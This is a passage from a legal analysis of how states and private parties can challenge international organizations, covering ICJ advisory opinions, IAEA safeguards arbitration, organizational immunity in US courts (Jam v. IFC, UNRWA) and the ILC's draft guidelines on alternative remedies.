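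A judgment before 2028 looks unlikely. Iran filed a narrower appeal in April 2025, against a Council decision in a case brought by Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, according to the ICJ's *Iran files an application against Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom* (2025). That appeal concerns only the Council's jurisdiction, and the Court has already extended the deadlines for the second round of written arguments. Because an appeal suspends the decision, even a weak one gives the losing state a few years' delay, but it does end in a ruling, unlike an appeal to the empty Appellate Body.

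### Asking the Court for an opinion

Most founding treaties contain nothing like Article 84. A state that thinks an organ has acted unlawfully may still be able to bring the question before the Court through an advisory opinion. Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly and the Security Council can request an opinion on any legal question. Other UN organs and specialized agencies, such as ICAO, need the General Assembly's authorization and can ask only about legal questions within the scope of their own activities. States cannot request an opinion themselves, so a state with a complaint first has to win a vote inside the organization it is complaining about.

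In 1959, Liberia and Panama challenged a decision by the Assembly of the Intergovernmental Maritime Consultative Organization (IMCO), a new shipping body that is now the International Maritime Organization. IMCO's convention provided for a Maritime Safety Committee of fourteen members elected by the Assembly, at least eight of which had to be "the largest ship-owning nations". Liberia ranked third in the world by registered tonnage and Panama eighth, but the Assembly elected neither. Several European governments argued that foreigners owned many of the ships under those two flags, and that the word "elected" gave the Assembly a choice in any case.

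The election took place on 15 January 1959. Four days later, according to the order in the ICJ's *Constitution of the Maritime Safety Committee* (1959), the Assembly resolved to ask the Court whether the committee complied with the convention. On 8 June 1960 the judges answered, by nine votes to five, that it did not. They interpreted "largest ship-owning nations" by registered tonnage, so the Assembly had no discretion over the eight seats reserved for those nations and could choose only who filled the rest.

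An advisory opinion does not bind anyone unless a treaty or statute gives it binding force, as some did for opinions on staff tribunal judgments. IMCO's Assembly could have noted the opinion and kept its committee, but it acted on the opinion at its next session, in a resolution of 6 April 1961 titled *Report on Request by the First Assembly for an Advisory Opinion* (1961). The Assembly dissolved the committee, elected a new one that included Liberia and Panama, and confirmed the old committee's measures so that two years of safety work did not become void. Governments later amended the convention to give every member a seat.

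The IMCO case is encouraging, but it was an easy one. The question was how to interpret a few words of the convention, no important security interest was at stake, and the same Assembly that had made the mistake wanted an authoritative answer. A majority that is confident of its position, or afraid of losing, can vote against requesting an advisory opinion.

### Nuclear safeguards and the protected finding

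The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) accepts binding arbitration with individual states, but not over its most serious findings. Under a safeguards agreement, a state declares its nuclear material and lets inspectors verify that none of it goes into weapons. Fisher (2023) stresses that the agency's Statute does not apply safeguards by itself, so a state's position also depends on its own agreement. Agreements with states that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and do not have nuclear weapons follow a model text, INFCIRC/153.

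Paragraph 22 of the model allows either side to take a dispute about the agreement to arbitration if they cannot settle it. Each side names one arbitrator, and those two choose a third as chair. If a side names nobody within 30 days, the President of the International Court of Justice can make the appointment on request, so neither side can delay the arbitration by not naming anyone. The award binds the state and the agency. The clause goes further than the Chicago Convention because the organization itself is the opposing party.

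The same paragraph excludes any dispute over a finding under paragraph 19, or over action based on one. Paragraph 19 applies when the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, finds that the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted to weapons. The Board may then report the state to the UN Security Council, cut off technical assistance and suspend the state's membership rights. The Board must first give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it.

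Suppose inspectors cannot account for 20 kilograms of enriched uranium. The state could ask arbitrators whether the agreement obliged it to open a particular storeroom, but not whether the Board was right to conclude that diversion remained possible. The position is less clear if a state breaks its reporting duties although no material is missing, and the Board declares it non-compliant. On a literal reading, the exception covers only the inability to verify, so such a state could arguably go to arbitration. Fisher examines whether states can use these clauses to contest alleged violations at all.

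There are good reasons to keep the finding itself away from arbitrators. A state hiding uranium would gain most from a long case, as the frozen MH17 decision shows on a less dangerous subject. Some of the evidence may come from intelligence services that would not share it with a tribunal. The Board is also judging how much assurance the inspections provide, not whether the state is guilty of building a bomb, and governments may reasonably want to make that judgment themselves because they will have to deal with the consequences.

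But the consequences can include sanctions, and the state has to dispel suspicion about something it may not have done. Its only guaranteed hearing is before the Board, whose members are governments, some of which may be its rivals. Urgency doesn't fully justify the exception, because paragraph 18 of the same model already lets the Board demand urgent action from a state while a dispute is pending. The drafters could have treated findings the same way, allowing arbitration without suspending the findings in the meantime. The problem of secret evidence is harder to solve, and is probably the best defense of the exception as it stands.

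### A clause, a willing government and time

Governments have to agree on an appeal or arbitration clause before they know who will need it. Once a dispute has begun, the side that expects to lose has little reason to accept one. Only states can use the procedures in the Chicago Convention and the safeguards agreements. The 2017 closures cut Qatar Airways off from the airspace of four countries, but the airline could not file a complaint with the Council or appeal to the Court. Neither could the families of the people killed on MH17, who had to rely on the Dutch and Australian governments. Those governments formally held Russia responsible in May 2018 and went to the Council in 2022. More than twelve years after the crash, they still have no final ruling.

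## Suing an organization in a national court

In a national court, unlike at the ICAO Council, a company or a farmer can file a case without a government's help. Plaintiffs usually bring ordinary claims under national law, such as negligence or breach of contract, rather than appealing the organization's decision. They ask for money or an order to stop the harm. Judges who reach these claims decide the facts and the law for themselves, but they must first decide whether the organization is immune.

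### Where immunity comes from

International organizations get their immunity from treaties and national statutes. Under Article 105 of the UN Charter, the UN has the immunities it needs to fulfill its purposes in the territory of every member. The 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations specifies that the UN is immune from "every form of legal process" unless it expressly waives its immunity in a particular case. Even then, nobody may seize UN property to enforce a judgment. An organization's immunity may also come from a headquarters agreement, a treaty with the country that hosts its offices. Some founding treaties, such as the International Monetary Fund's, provide full immunity themselves.

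National law determines whether a judge can apply such a treaty. A federal appeals court in New York held in 2010 that the 1946 Convention binds American courts directly. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that the immunity clause in the World Health Organization's constitution does not bind them without further legislation, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *U.S. Immunity of International Organizations Since Jam v. IFC*.

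The United States also has a statute, the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945, which protects only organizations that the president designates by executive order. The president can later limit or withdraw the protection. In a court filing about a UN agency, the United States (2026) said that the UN and its organs have absolute immunity under the Convention, while designated organizations have weaker immunity under the statute.

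Immunity is meant to keep any one member's courts from directing an organization that belongs to all its members. The US government made this argument when Haitians sued the UN over a cholera epidemic associated with poor sanitation among its peacekeepers. It said the UN could not do its work if it faced lawsuits in many countries, contradictory court orders, judges' intervention in sensitive policy, and legal bills that member states would have to pay. An appeals court in New York upheld the UN's immunity in 2016. A note in the *American Journal of International Law*, *Jam v. International Finance Corp* (2019), uses the same epidemic to illustrate the drawbacks of immunity. People whom an organization harms may have nowhere to seek a remedy, and the organization has less reason to be careful.

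### The Tata Mundra power plant

The case that gave this note its title arose from a loan for the coal-fired Tata Mundra plant on the coast of Gujarat in western India. In the late 2000s, the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the arm of the World Bank that finances private companies, lent $450 million to Coastal Gujarat Power Limited, a subsidiary of Tata Power, to help build the plant. The loan agreement required the company to follow environmental and social plans designed to protect people living nearby.

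Residents complained to the IFC's own ombudsman. Its audit found that the company had not met its obligations and that the IFC had neither supervised the project adequately nor withdrawn the financing. The IFC's management disputed much of the audit, and the ombudsman could not order the IFC to act. According to the later lawsuit, the IFC took no action against the borrower.

In 2015 a group of farmers and fishermen sued the IFC in Washington, where it has its headquarters. They could not sue it at home in India, where it is immune. They alleged that the plant had destroyed or contaminated much of the surrounding land, air and water, and sought damages and an injunction for negligence, nuisance, trespass and breach of contract.

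The trial court and the D.C. Circuit both dismissed the case, relying on an older ruling that the 1945 statute gave designated organizations absolute immunity. The statute gives them the "same immunity" from suit "as is enjoyed by foreign governments". In 1945 foreign governments had almost complete immunity in American courts. In 1952 the State Department adopted a narrower rule, under which a foreign state is immune for its public acts but not for its commercial ones. Congress wrote this rule into the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976. The case therefore depended on whether "same immunity" meant the immunity foreign governments had in 1945 or the immunity they had at the time of the lawsuit.

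On 27 February 2019 the US Supreme Court decided by seven votes to one that the statute gives international organizations the immunity foreign governments have now, not the immunity they had when it was enacted. The majority reasoned that the words "same as" keep the two kinds of immunity equal as the law changes. It also relied on the ordinary rule that when a statute refers to a general body of law, courts apply that law as it stands when the question arises. The IFC warned that this reading would lead to a large number of lawsuits. The Court answered that the statute sets only a default, and that states can write stronger immunity into an organization's founding treaty.

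Justice Stephen Breyer dissented. He thought Congress had wanted to encourage organizations to settle in the United States after the war, and he worried that much of a development bank's core work might count as commercial. His reading is harder to accept given that the House of Representatives had passed a version that expressly gave organizations absolute immunity, and the Senate removed those words.

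The ruling also exposed organizations to later changes in the law on foreign states. In 2023 the Supreme Court held that the 1976 act does not protect foreign states from criminal prosecution, but it did not decide whether other law does. Transnational Litigation Blog warns that prosecutors might use the 2023 decision against organizations that deliver aid in places under US sanctions.

### Why the villagers still lost

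Under the 1976 act, a foreign state keeps its immunity unless an exception applies, and since 2019 the same has been true of organizations protected only by the statute. The villagers relied on the commercial-activity exception. For it to apply, the activity must be commercial, the lawsuit must be "based upon" that activity, and the activity must have a sufficient connection to the United States. Whether an activity is commercial depends on its nature, not its purpose, so a government that buys boots for its army is making a commercial purchase.

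The main difficulty was the requirement that a lawsuit be "based upon" the activity. Judges look for the "gravamen" of the complaint, meaning the conduct that injured the plaintiff. In 2015 the Supreme Court applied this test to a Californian who had bought a rail pass from an American travel agent and was badly injured at a station in Innsbruck. Although the sale was commercial and took place in the United States, the Austrian railway kept its immunity because the injury came from what happened on the platform.

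The Gujarat case ended the same way. Curtis' *Immunity of International Organizations* (2020), a law firm's review of the first rulings after the Supreme Court's decision, explains the trial court's reasoning. The judge saw the core of the complaint as the IFC's alleged failure to ensure that the plant's design, construction and operation met the standards in the loan agreement. That conduct was centered in India, so the exception did not apply. The judge did not decide whether the loan was commercial. The D.C. Circuit agreed in 2021 that the core of the conduct lay outside the United States. After six years, the courts had ruled only on immunity and had not considered whether the IFC was responsible for the pollution.

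The courts' choice of place is debatable. A failure to supervise a loan occurs at the lender's offices as much as at the borrower's plant, and the IFC's headquarters are in Washington. The courts' approach makes it very hard to sue a development bank in the United States over the projects it finances abroad, which are most of its work. It also meant that the villagers' case belonged in India, where the IFC was immune.

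The IFC had also asked for dismissal on the ground that a court in another country would be more convenient. Dismissal on that ground might have served the villagers better, because American judges can make it conditional on the defendant agreeing to accept the other court's jurisdiction.

Chinese villagers met the same obstacle when they sued the World Bank over a dam it had helped finance. They alleged that local officials had embezzled their resettlement money while the Bank failed to keep a close watch. The court found that the core of the case lay in China. It also rejected the argument that the Bank had waived its immunity. The Bank's founding treaty allows lawsuits against it in countries where it has an office, but American courts have long read this clause as covering only claims where a waiver would further the Bank's objectives. The Bank benefits from letting investors and suppliers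 sue, because it would otherwise struggle to sell bonds or hire contractors. It gains nothing comparable from lawsuits by displaced villagers, so the test favors people who could have bargained for protection anyway.

Plaintiffs do better when the conduct took place in the United States. A World Bank employee who lived and worked there sued after the Bank's health plan refused to pay for his daughter's treatment. The court held that the Bank had acted like any private insurer, and it let the claim go ahead. Curtis cautions that the ruling may not help all staff, because other courts do not treat the employment of civil servants and diplomats as commercial.

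In 2022, the D.C. Circuit also let Cuban doctors proceed with one claim against the Pan American Health Organization. The doctors described a medical program in Brazil as forced labor, but this claim was about payments that the organization allegedly passed on, for a fee, through a bank account in Washington.

A separate exception covers injuries and property damage in the United States, but not policy judgments. A New York court relied on both limits in 2021 to dismiss a class action over the World Health Organization's response to COVID-19.

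### UNRWA and what counts as the UN

None of these exceptions applies to an organization that the 1946 Convention protects. Litigation over UNRWA, the UN agency that provides schools, clinics and aid to Palestinian refugees, has therefore depended on whether the agency is legally part of the UN.

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 and killed about 1,200 people, victims and their relatives sued UNRWA in New York, Delaware and Washington. The New York plaintiffs alleged that UNRWA had knowingly let Hamas use its premises for tunnels, command centers and weapons stores, and that some of its staff took part in the attack. The Center for Constitutional Rights' *Estate of Sivan Sha'arabany, et al. v. UNRWA USA National Committee Inc*, a page by lawyers for a charity that is also a defendant, cites a UN-commissioned review. The review reported in April 2024 that Israel had yet to provide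 evidence that a significant number of UNRWA employees belonged to terrorist organizations. The courts have taken up the dispute over immunity before testing any of these allegations.

The UN General Assembly created UNRWA by resolution in December 1949. If that makes it a "subsidiary organ" of the UN, the Convention covers it. The UN's "specialized agencies", such as the World Health Organization, are separate organizations with their own treaties. Another convention gives them immunity, but the United States never ratified it. No president has designated UNRWA by name under the 1945 statute either, so if UNRWA were a specialized agency, it might have no immunity in American courts.

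In 2024, under President Biden, the Justice Department twice told the New York court that UNRWA was a UN subsidiary organ and immune. In April 2025, under President Trump, the department took the opposite position in a letter. It argued that the General Assembly had lacked the authority to create UNRWA, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *On UNRWA's Immunity*, which calls the letter's arguments absurd. The department also argued that UNRWA works more like a specialized agency, partly because the UN does not control its daily activities (Debevoise, *District Court Reaffirms Immunity of UN Subsidiary Organs Under U.S. Law*, 2025).

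Judge Analisa Torres dismissed the New York case on 30 September 2025, holding that UNRWA and its officials were immune. She found that the Convention's text clearly covers the agency, and noted that General Assembly resolutions and the UN's organization chart treat it as a subsidiary organ. She gave little weight to either of the government's positions. The plaintiffs also argued that immunity cannot cover violations of *jus cogens*, the few rules that no state may set aside, such as the ban on torture. She answered that the Convention requires an express waiver and has no implied exceptions.

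Transnational Litigation Blog's *Court Rejects Trump Administration's Immunity Statement in UNRWA Case* faults the judge for making the plaintiffs disprove immunity, but considers the result correct and the case not difficult. Her refusal to follow the government may matter more than her conclusion about UNRWA. If judges adopted the executive's latest view, an election in one member state could remove a UN agency's immunity there, which is the kind of pressure immunity exists to prevent.

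Within days, the plaintiffs' lawyer told reporters that they would appeal, according to Associated Press' *Judge dismisses lawsuit claiming UN agency enabled Hamas' deadly attack on Israel* (2025). He accepted that UNRWA has some immunity but denied that it is absolute. In January 2026 a group of former officials, including three former attorneys general, asked to support the appeal. In *Motion of Former National Security and Foreign Policy Officials* (2026), they argue that judges owe deference to the president and Congress on diplomacy and national security, even after a change of position, and that the Convention covers only the UN itself and not its subsidiary organs. The two arguments are in tension, because the Justice Department accepts that subsidiary organs are covered. The appeal was still pending in April 2026.

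That month the department made a different argument in the Washington case, that a subsidiary organ can exercise only powers its parent has. The General Assembly can discuss, recommend, commission studies and approve budgets, but it does not run schools or distribute food. On this view, an agency that does those things on a large scale cannot be the Assembly's subsidiary organ.

In its answer, UNRWA (2026) named the UN's refugee agency, children's fund and development program, which each have between 14,000 and 23,000 staff and, like UNRWA, do practical work. American courts have held all of them immune under the Convention, usually with the Justice Department's support. The department says their functions, funding and ties to the Assembly differ from UNRWA's. But a rule that the Assembly's organs may only deliberate would seem to threaten them too. The International Court of Justice had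 also described UNRWA as a subsidiary organ in an October 2025 advisory opinion, three weeks after the New York ruling.

In Delaware, the plaintiffs added UNRWA to an existing lawsuit in August 2025, and UNRWA moved to dismiss the claims against it that December. *Plaintiffs' Answering Brief in Opposition to Defendant UNRWA's Motion to Dismiss* (2026) argues that the Convention does not cover subsidiary organs, that UNRWA is too independent to be one, and that it has no immunity for acts that are commercial, unnecessary to its functions or contrary to *jus cogens*. The plaintiffs mention its American staff, its fundraising and a US bank that handles its payroll. These links might help them under the 1976 act, but the Convention makes no exception for commercial activity. In its February 2026 reply, UNRWA again claimed absolute immunity as a subsidiary organ.

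### One unpaid bill, several outcomes

Suppose a laboratory in Maryland repairs equipment for an international organization in Washington, and the organization does not pay.

If a laboratory does repairs for a UN organ and isn't paid, it cannot sue unless the UN expressly waives immunity, even though the contract is an ordinary one. The UN should, however, offer it another way to settle the dispute. If the customer is a development bank protected only by the US International Organizations Immunities Act, the laboratory has a good chance of being heard, because paying for repairs is commercial and the work took place in the United States. A court might also find a waiver in the bank's founding treaty, since a bank needs suppliers to trust it. If the laboratory did the same work at a project site in Kenya, the connection with the United States would be weaker and the bank might keep its immunity.

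An organization's immunity depends as much on the country where it is sued as on the contract. A specialized agency that has to rely on the 1945 statute in Washington may have full treaty immunity in a state that ratified the convention the United States rejected. The laboratory would do best to ask for an express waiver or an arbitration clause before starting work.

### When immunity is not the obstacle

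Plaintiffs who overcome immunity still need a claim that national law recognizes, as the Delaware case shows. It began in March 2024 as a lawsuit against UNRWA USA, an American charity that raises money for the agency and has no immunity as an international organization. On 8 August 2025 the court dismissed the complaint for failure to state a claim, which means that the plaintiffs would not be entitled to a remedy even if everything they alleged were true. They filed an amended complaint, and UNRWA USA (2025) asked the court that October to dismiss it on the same ground.

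The Gujarat villagers would have faced a similar test. Polluting a neighbor's land is a familiar legal wrong, but the IFC did not run the plant, so they would have had to show that a lender owes a duty to people living near its borrower's project and that better supervision would have prevented the damage. The loan agreement helped show what the IFC had expected of the company, but the villagers had not signed it.

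An applicant that was refused a loan or research grant would usually have a weaker case than a party whose property the organization had damaged or whose contract it had broken, because national law rarely gives anyone a right to an international organization's money. Even if the organization had no immunity, a national judge could not normally annul the refusal for breaching the organization's own selection rules.

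## The duty to offer another remedy

People who cannot sue an international organization in national courts because of its immunity often argue that it owes them another way to have their claims decided. International courts and expert bodies have accepted much of this argument since the 1990s. They have been less willing to hold that an organization loses its immunity if it offers no alternative.

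### The argument and its weak step

The argument starts from the right of access to justice. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights and Article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, let people bring certain legal claims before an independent tribunal. States may restrict the right, but only for a legitimate aim and by proportionate means. *Statement by Mr. Mario Oyarzábal on the Third Report* (2026) adds that human rights bodies expect this access to work in practice, including for people who face economic or language barriers.

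The second premise is that immunity closes national courts to claims against an organization, which is largely true of the UN and less true of development banks. Oyarzábal notes that this protection is one-sided, because an immune organization can still sue in the same courts. Most disputes with private parties arise under national law, so immunity also keeps claimants from the judges who know that law best.

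Third, the governments that promised access to a court also granted the immunity. They should not be able to escape that promise by handing a task to an organization that nobody can sue. Claimants conclude that the organization must offer an alternative.

That conclusion does not quite follow, because human rights treaties bind the states that ratified them, and international organizations are almost never parties. A state may breach its own obligations by granting an organization immunity, but a duty on the organization needs a separate source, such as a clause in its founding treaty or in its agreement with the host country.

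It is also unclear what a judge should do if the organization has such a duty and does not fulfill it. The judge could hear the case despite the immunity, or an international court could hold the host state responsible for granting it. The claimant could also go without a remedy, as has usually happened to people with claims against the UN.

### Two programmers and the European Space Agency

The leading case began as an employment dispute. From 1977, Richard Waite and Terry Kennedy worked as programmers at the European Space Agency's operations center in Darmstadt, Germany, but private firms employed them and hired them out to the agency. In 1990 they learned that their contracts would not continue. They sued the agency in the local labor court, arguing that it had become their employer under German law on temporary workers. The agency claimed immunity, and the German courts dismissed the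 case.

The two men then brought a case against Germany at the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany*, decided on 18 February 1999, the judges agreed that states cannot avoid their human rights obligations by setting up an organization and giving it immunity. They also accepted that protecting an organization's independence is a legitimate aim. The outcome then depended on whether the immunity was proportionate to that aim. The judges held that a "material factor" was whether the men had "reasonable alternative means" of protecting their rights.

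The judges thought that they did, because the men could have gone to the agency's own Appeals Board and could have sought damages from the firms that had hired them out. The court unanimously found no violation.

These alternatives were rather weak. The Appeals Board was for staff, and whether Waite and Kennedy were staff was in dispute. A claim for damages against the firms could not make the agency the applicants' employer. The judges ruled without waiting to see whether the Board would take the case. A "material factor" is also weaker than a condition, because a court can weigh it against other factors and still uphold the immunity.

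Some national courts have nevertheless treated the alternative as almost a condition of immunity. In 2003 a Brussels labor court allowed a former employee, Siedler, to sue the Western European Union, a defense organization that has since closed. The organization had a staff appeals commission, but it appointed the members itself for short terms, and the judges did not consider them independent enough. Belgium's highest court upheld the ruling in 2009. In 2005 the highest civil court in France let a dismissed employee sue the African Development Bank, which had no staff tribunal at the time of the dismissal. These rulings give organizations a practical reason to run a decent internal procedure. But they all concern employment, where organizations can provide an alternative fairly easily by setting up or joining a staff tribunal.

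### Srebrenica

The European court limited its reasoning in *Waite and Kennedy* in a later case about the Srebrenica massacre. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces overran Srebrenica, a town that the UN had declared a safe area and that Dutch peacekeepers were guarding, and murdered about 8,000 Bosniak men and boys. In 2007 a foundation representing victims' relatives sued the UN and the Netherlands in The Hague. Dutch courts at every level held that the UN was immune. The relatives then brought a case against the Netherlands in the European court, relying on *Waite and Kennedy* because the UN had offered them no other procedure.

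In June 2013 the court declared the complaint inadmissible. It accepted that the relatives had no other remedy, but held that this did not by itself make the immunity a breach of Article 6. The peacekeepers had acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets the Security Council authorize force. The court reasoned that if national judges could rule on such operations, individual states could interfere with the UN's central task of keeping the peace. It also found that the Netherlands was not to blame for the UN's failure to provide a procedure, so Article 6 did not require Dutch courts to hear the case. Finally, the court rejected the relatives' argument that immunity could not cover a failure to prevent genocide.

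The two rulings are consistent if the availability of another remedy is only one of the factors the court weighs. Against the right to a hearing, the court gave little weight to the space agency's staffing arrangements and a great deal to a Security Council operation. The drawback is that the court was least willing to insist on a remedy in organizations' most important operations, where they do the most serious harm.

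The relatives did get a ruling against the Netherlands, which has no immunity in its own courts. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court held the state liable for 10 percent of the damage suffered by the families of about 350 men whom the peacekeepers had sent out of their compound. The court based that share on its estimate that the men would have had a 10 percent chance of survival if they had been allowed to stay. This route is open only to claimants who can trace the harm to a particular state's decisions and sue that state in its own courts.

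### Cholera in Haiti

The 1946 Convention that gives the UN immunity also requires it, under section 29, to "make provisions for appropriate modes of settlement" of contract disputes and other disputes "of a private law character" to which it is a party. The clause is binding, so claimants do not need the human rights argument to establish a duty. The Haitian cholera claims tested how much this duty helps claimants in practice.

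Cholera broke out in Haiti in October 2010 along a river system downstream of a UN base that housed peacekeepers from Nepal. The country had no earlier recorded outbreak in modern times. The disease killed about 10,000 people and made some 800,000 ill. A UN-appointed panel of scientists reported in 2011 that the base's sanitation was not good enough to keep human waste out of a nearby stream, but attributed the epidemic to a combination of circumstances. In 2013 the same scientists, writing independently, called the peacekeepers the most likely source.

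In November 2011 lawyers for about 5,000 victims filed claims with the UN mission. They asked for compensation, a public apology and investment in clean water and sanitation. They also asked for a standing claims commission, which the UN had promised in its agreement with Haiti on the mission's legal status. The UN has made this promise in many such agreements but has never set up a commission under any of them.

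In February 2013, after fifteen months, the UN's legal office answered that the claims were "not receivable" under section 29 because considering them would involve a review of political and policy matters. The UN was the defendant, but it also decided whether the claims qualified for a hearing. It barely explained its reasons, and the victims could not appeal.

The answer is hard to defend. A landowner who lets sewage into a river commits an ordinary legal wrong, and the UN regularly compensates people whom its vehicles injure. Deciding how fast convoys should drive is as much a matter of policy as screening soldiers for disease. Money probably explains the refusal better. In 1998 the UN General Assembly capped compensation for injury or death in peacekeeping at $50,000 a person. At that rate, paying everyone who fell ill would have cost about $40 billion, or roughly five years of the UN's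 peacekeeping budget. A claims commission could have awarded smaller sums or limited the categories of claimant, and the UN might have negotiated a lump sum with Haiti. The UN avoided these questions by finding that the claims did not qualify at all.

The victims then sued in New York, arguing that the UN could not keep its immunity while ignoring section 29. The appeals court rejected this argument in August 2016 because it found nothing in the Convention that makes immunity depend on compliance with section 29. The International Court of Justice had similarly treated immunity and compensation as separate questions in a 1999 advisory opinion on a UN expert whom companies were suing in Malaysia. It said that claims against the UN belong in the UN's own settlement procedures rather than national courts, but in Haiti the UN had refused to provide such a procedure.

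Only a government could have pursued the matter. Under Section 30 of the Convention, if the UN and a member disagree about the treaty, the International Court of Justice gives an advisory opinion that both must accept as decisive. Haiti never started that process. Its government depended on UN troops and aid, and may have seen little to gain from a dispute.

Public pressure achieved more than the lawsuit. On 1 December 2016 the Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, apologized to Haitians and said the UN had not done enough about the outbreak. He spoke of a moral responsibility but did not accept a legal one. The apology mattered to many victims. The UN also announced a plan to raise $400 million over two years, half to fight cholera and improve sanitation and half for the people and communities worst affected. But the plan relied on voluntary contributions, and by 2020 its fund had received only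 about 5 percent of the target. That would have come to about $25 for each person who fell ill if none of it had been spent on pipes and clinics.

### From a staff dispute to a general guideline

Six of the International Law Commission's twelve draft guidelines on disputes involving international organizations, numbers 7 to 12, deal with private parties. Their most demanding wording comes from *M.L.D. v. Philippines*, a case before the Human Rights Committee, the experts who monitor compliance with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. According to *Settlement of disputes to which international organizations are parties* (Fife, 2026), the Committee considered it "incumbent" on international organizations to offer reasonable alternative means of settling labor disputes with their staff, and referred to fair trial guarantees and to the avoidance of arbitrariness and denial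 of justice.

The Committee hears complaints only against states, and its conclusions are not binding as a court judgment is. *M.L.D.* and *Waite and Kennedy* also both concerned employment, so the Commission went further than its two main precedents when it applied their language to every private party. That may well be the right policy, but the case law gives much weaker support to a villager near a peacekeeping base than to a dismissed clerk.

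Guideline 7 limits this part of the text to disputes with private parties. Guideline 8 recommends that the two sides settle their disputes by whatever peaceful means suit the case, taking into account any "disparity between them". The Commission added this phrase because an organization usually has more power than the person complaining, but it also covers the reverse, such as a small agency facing a large contractor.

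Under Guideline 9, which is addressed to states, the immunity of organizations "is to be respected" so that they can work independently and effectively. Reinisch, who led the project, had written only of "jurisdictional" immunity, meaning protection from lawsuits. The drafters removed the word so that the guideline would also cover protection from seizure of an organization's property.

The Commission added guideline 10 as a counterweight. Organizations should try to settle their disputes with private parties, and they "shall make provision for appropriate modes" of doing so. The phrase comes from section 29, but the guideline is not limited to contracts and disputes of a private law character. Under this wording, the UN could not have dismissed the cholera claims on the ground it gave in 2013. The drafters found a precedent for the wider scope in the headquarters agreement between Canada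 and the International Civil Aviation Organization. The guideline requires an organization to provide a procedure, but not to reach a settlement.

Under Guideline 11, national courts or a reasonable alternative, such as arbitration or an administrative tribunal, should be more widely available to private parties. Any remedy the organization offers must be effective and must not amount to "arbitrariness or denial of justice". Fife explains that the alternative need not resemble a court and could even be an ombudsperson. This gives organizations considerable discretion, because an ombudsperson can usually only make recommendations. The UN mission in Kosovo was free to ignore the findings of its human rights panel, so the panel would be hard to describe as effective, but the guideline does not rule out such a body in advance.

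Guideline 12 applies to courts, arbitrators and tribunals, which must meet the procedural requirements of the rule of law and human rights. These include due process and independent, impartial adjudicators. Some members preferred the phrase "fair trial guarantees", which the Human Rights Committee had used. Others thought the phrase suited only courts, and their view prevailed.

### "Should", "shall" and "is to be"

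The Commission's members argued at length over which verbs to use in the guidelines. Some wanted "should" throughout because the guidelines are recommendations. Oyarzábal, also a member, asked for "shall". He objected that a treaty granting immunity already binds its parties, so saying that states "should" respect the immunity might make a legal duty look optional. The drafters settled on "is to be respected", which Fife describes as more normative than "should".

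Some private parties have a legal right to a settlement procedure under a treaty or contract, which was a similar reason to use "shall" in guideline 8. The drafters kept "should" there because they worried that "shall" would be too strict if people read "party" and "dispute" broadly. They chose "shall" in guideline 10 because the sentence copies clauses from binding treaties. This explanation works for the UN, which section 29 already binds, but for an organization with no such clause, "shall" in a non-binding text is still a recommendation.

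Oyarzábal's deeper criticism, which the final wording only partly addresses, was that a free choice of procedure means little when one side is much stronger. Mediation often takes place in an office the organization created, and an organization may appoint members of the review board that hears complaints against it. Arbitration is more independent but expensive. Austria told the Commission that private parties hardly ever arbitrate against organizations because of the cost, and UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, also called arbitration costly and slow. A lack of rules is not the obstacle, since the Permanent Court of Arbitration recognized the need for special rules as early as 1996 and published a set for disputes between organizations and private parties (PCA, 2025).

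Oyarzábal therefore wanted guideline 12 to list accessibility alongside independence and due process, but the drafters left that part of the guideline as Reinisch had proposed it. They added the words about disparity to guideline 8, but a claimant who cannot pay an arbitrator needs money or a cheaper forum, and the guidelines do not provide for either. Some members also wanted separate rules for different kinds of claim, which would have let the Commission ask for tribunals in staff cases and something quite different for communities harmed by a dam or a peacekeeping mission. The single standard was easier to agree on, but it leaves the hardest cases to interpretation.

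### What a recommendation can change

The Commission adopted the twelve guidelines on first reading in May 2026 and approved its commentaries on all of them on 23 July (International Law Commission, *Daily Bulletin*, 2026). Governments and organizations have until 1 December 2027 to comment (International Law Commission, *Seventy-seventh Session (2026)*, 2026). A second reading is therefore unlikely before 2028, after the election of a new Commission, and the wording may still change.

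The General Assembly's legal committee, in which every UN member sits, began its annual debate on the Commission's work on 26 October 2026, according to the UN Sixth Committee's *Report of the International Law Commission* (2026). Governments' earlier comments suggest what they may object to. According to Oyarzábal, the Nordic countries, China, Argentina, Bulgaria and Colombia expressed reservations when the Commission singled out arbitration and judicial settlement in its guidelines on disputes with states. Several feared that naming these methods would make them look preferable to negotiation or mediation. Guideline 11 names them again, though the drafters now present arbitration only as an example.

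The New York judges who dismissed the cholera case would have reached the same result even with the final guidelines, because a recommendation cannot add a condition to a treaty. A new treaty is unlikely to follow soon. The Commission finished its articles on the responsibility of international organizations in 2011, and they were still on the Assembly's provisional agenda in 2026, according to the UN Sixth Committee's *Responsibility of international organizations*.

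The Commission's texts can still influence judges and governments. In *The 77th Session of the International Law Commission*, Fedorov, Santalova and Buyankin (2026) expect the Commission's text on the immunity of state officials to affect practice even without a treaty, although some states may distance themselves from it. The guidelines on organizations could have a similarly mixed effect. A Belgian judge who doubts the independence of an appeals board could cite guidelines 11 and 12, and the organization's lawyers would reply with guideline 9.

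New agreements offer a better opportunity, because a country negotiating to host an organization can ask for a clause modeled on guideline 10. The duty becomes binding once both sides sign. The Haitian claims suggest that the clause should also name who decides whether a claim qualifies, set a deadline for the answer, and let the claimant start the procedure without a government's help, none of which Section 29 did.

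## Administrative tribunals and the dismissal of the OPCW's Director-General

Unlike the Haitian cholera victims, employees of international organizations can take their claims to a staff tribunal without a government's help, and the tribunal can order the organization to pay. In 2003 one of these tribunals ruled that the member states of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had unlawfully dismissed the organization's Director-General.

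### Courts for people who cannot go to court

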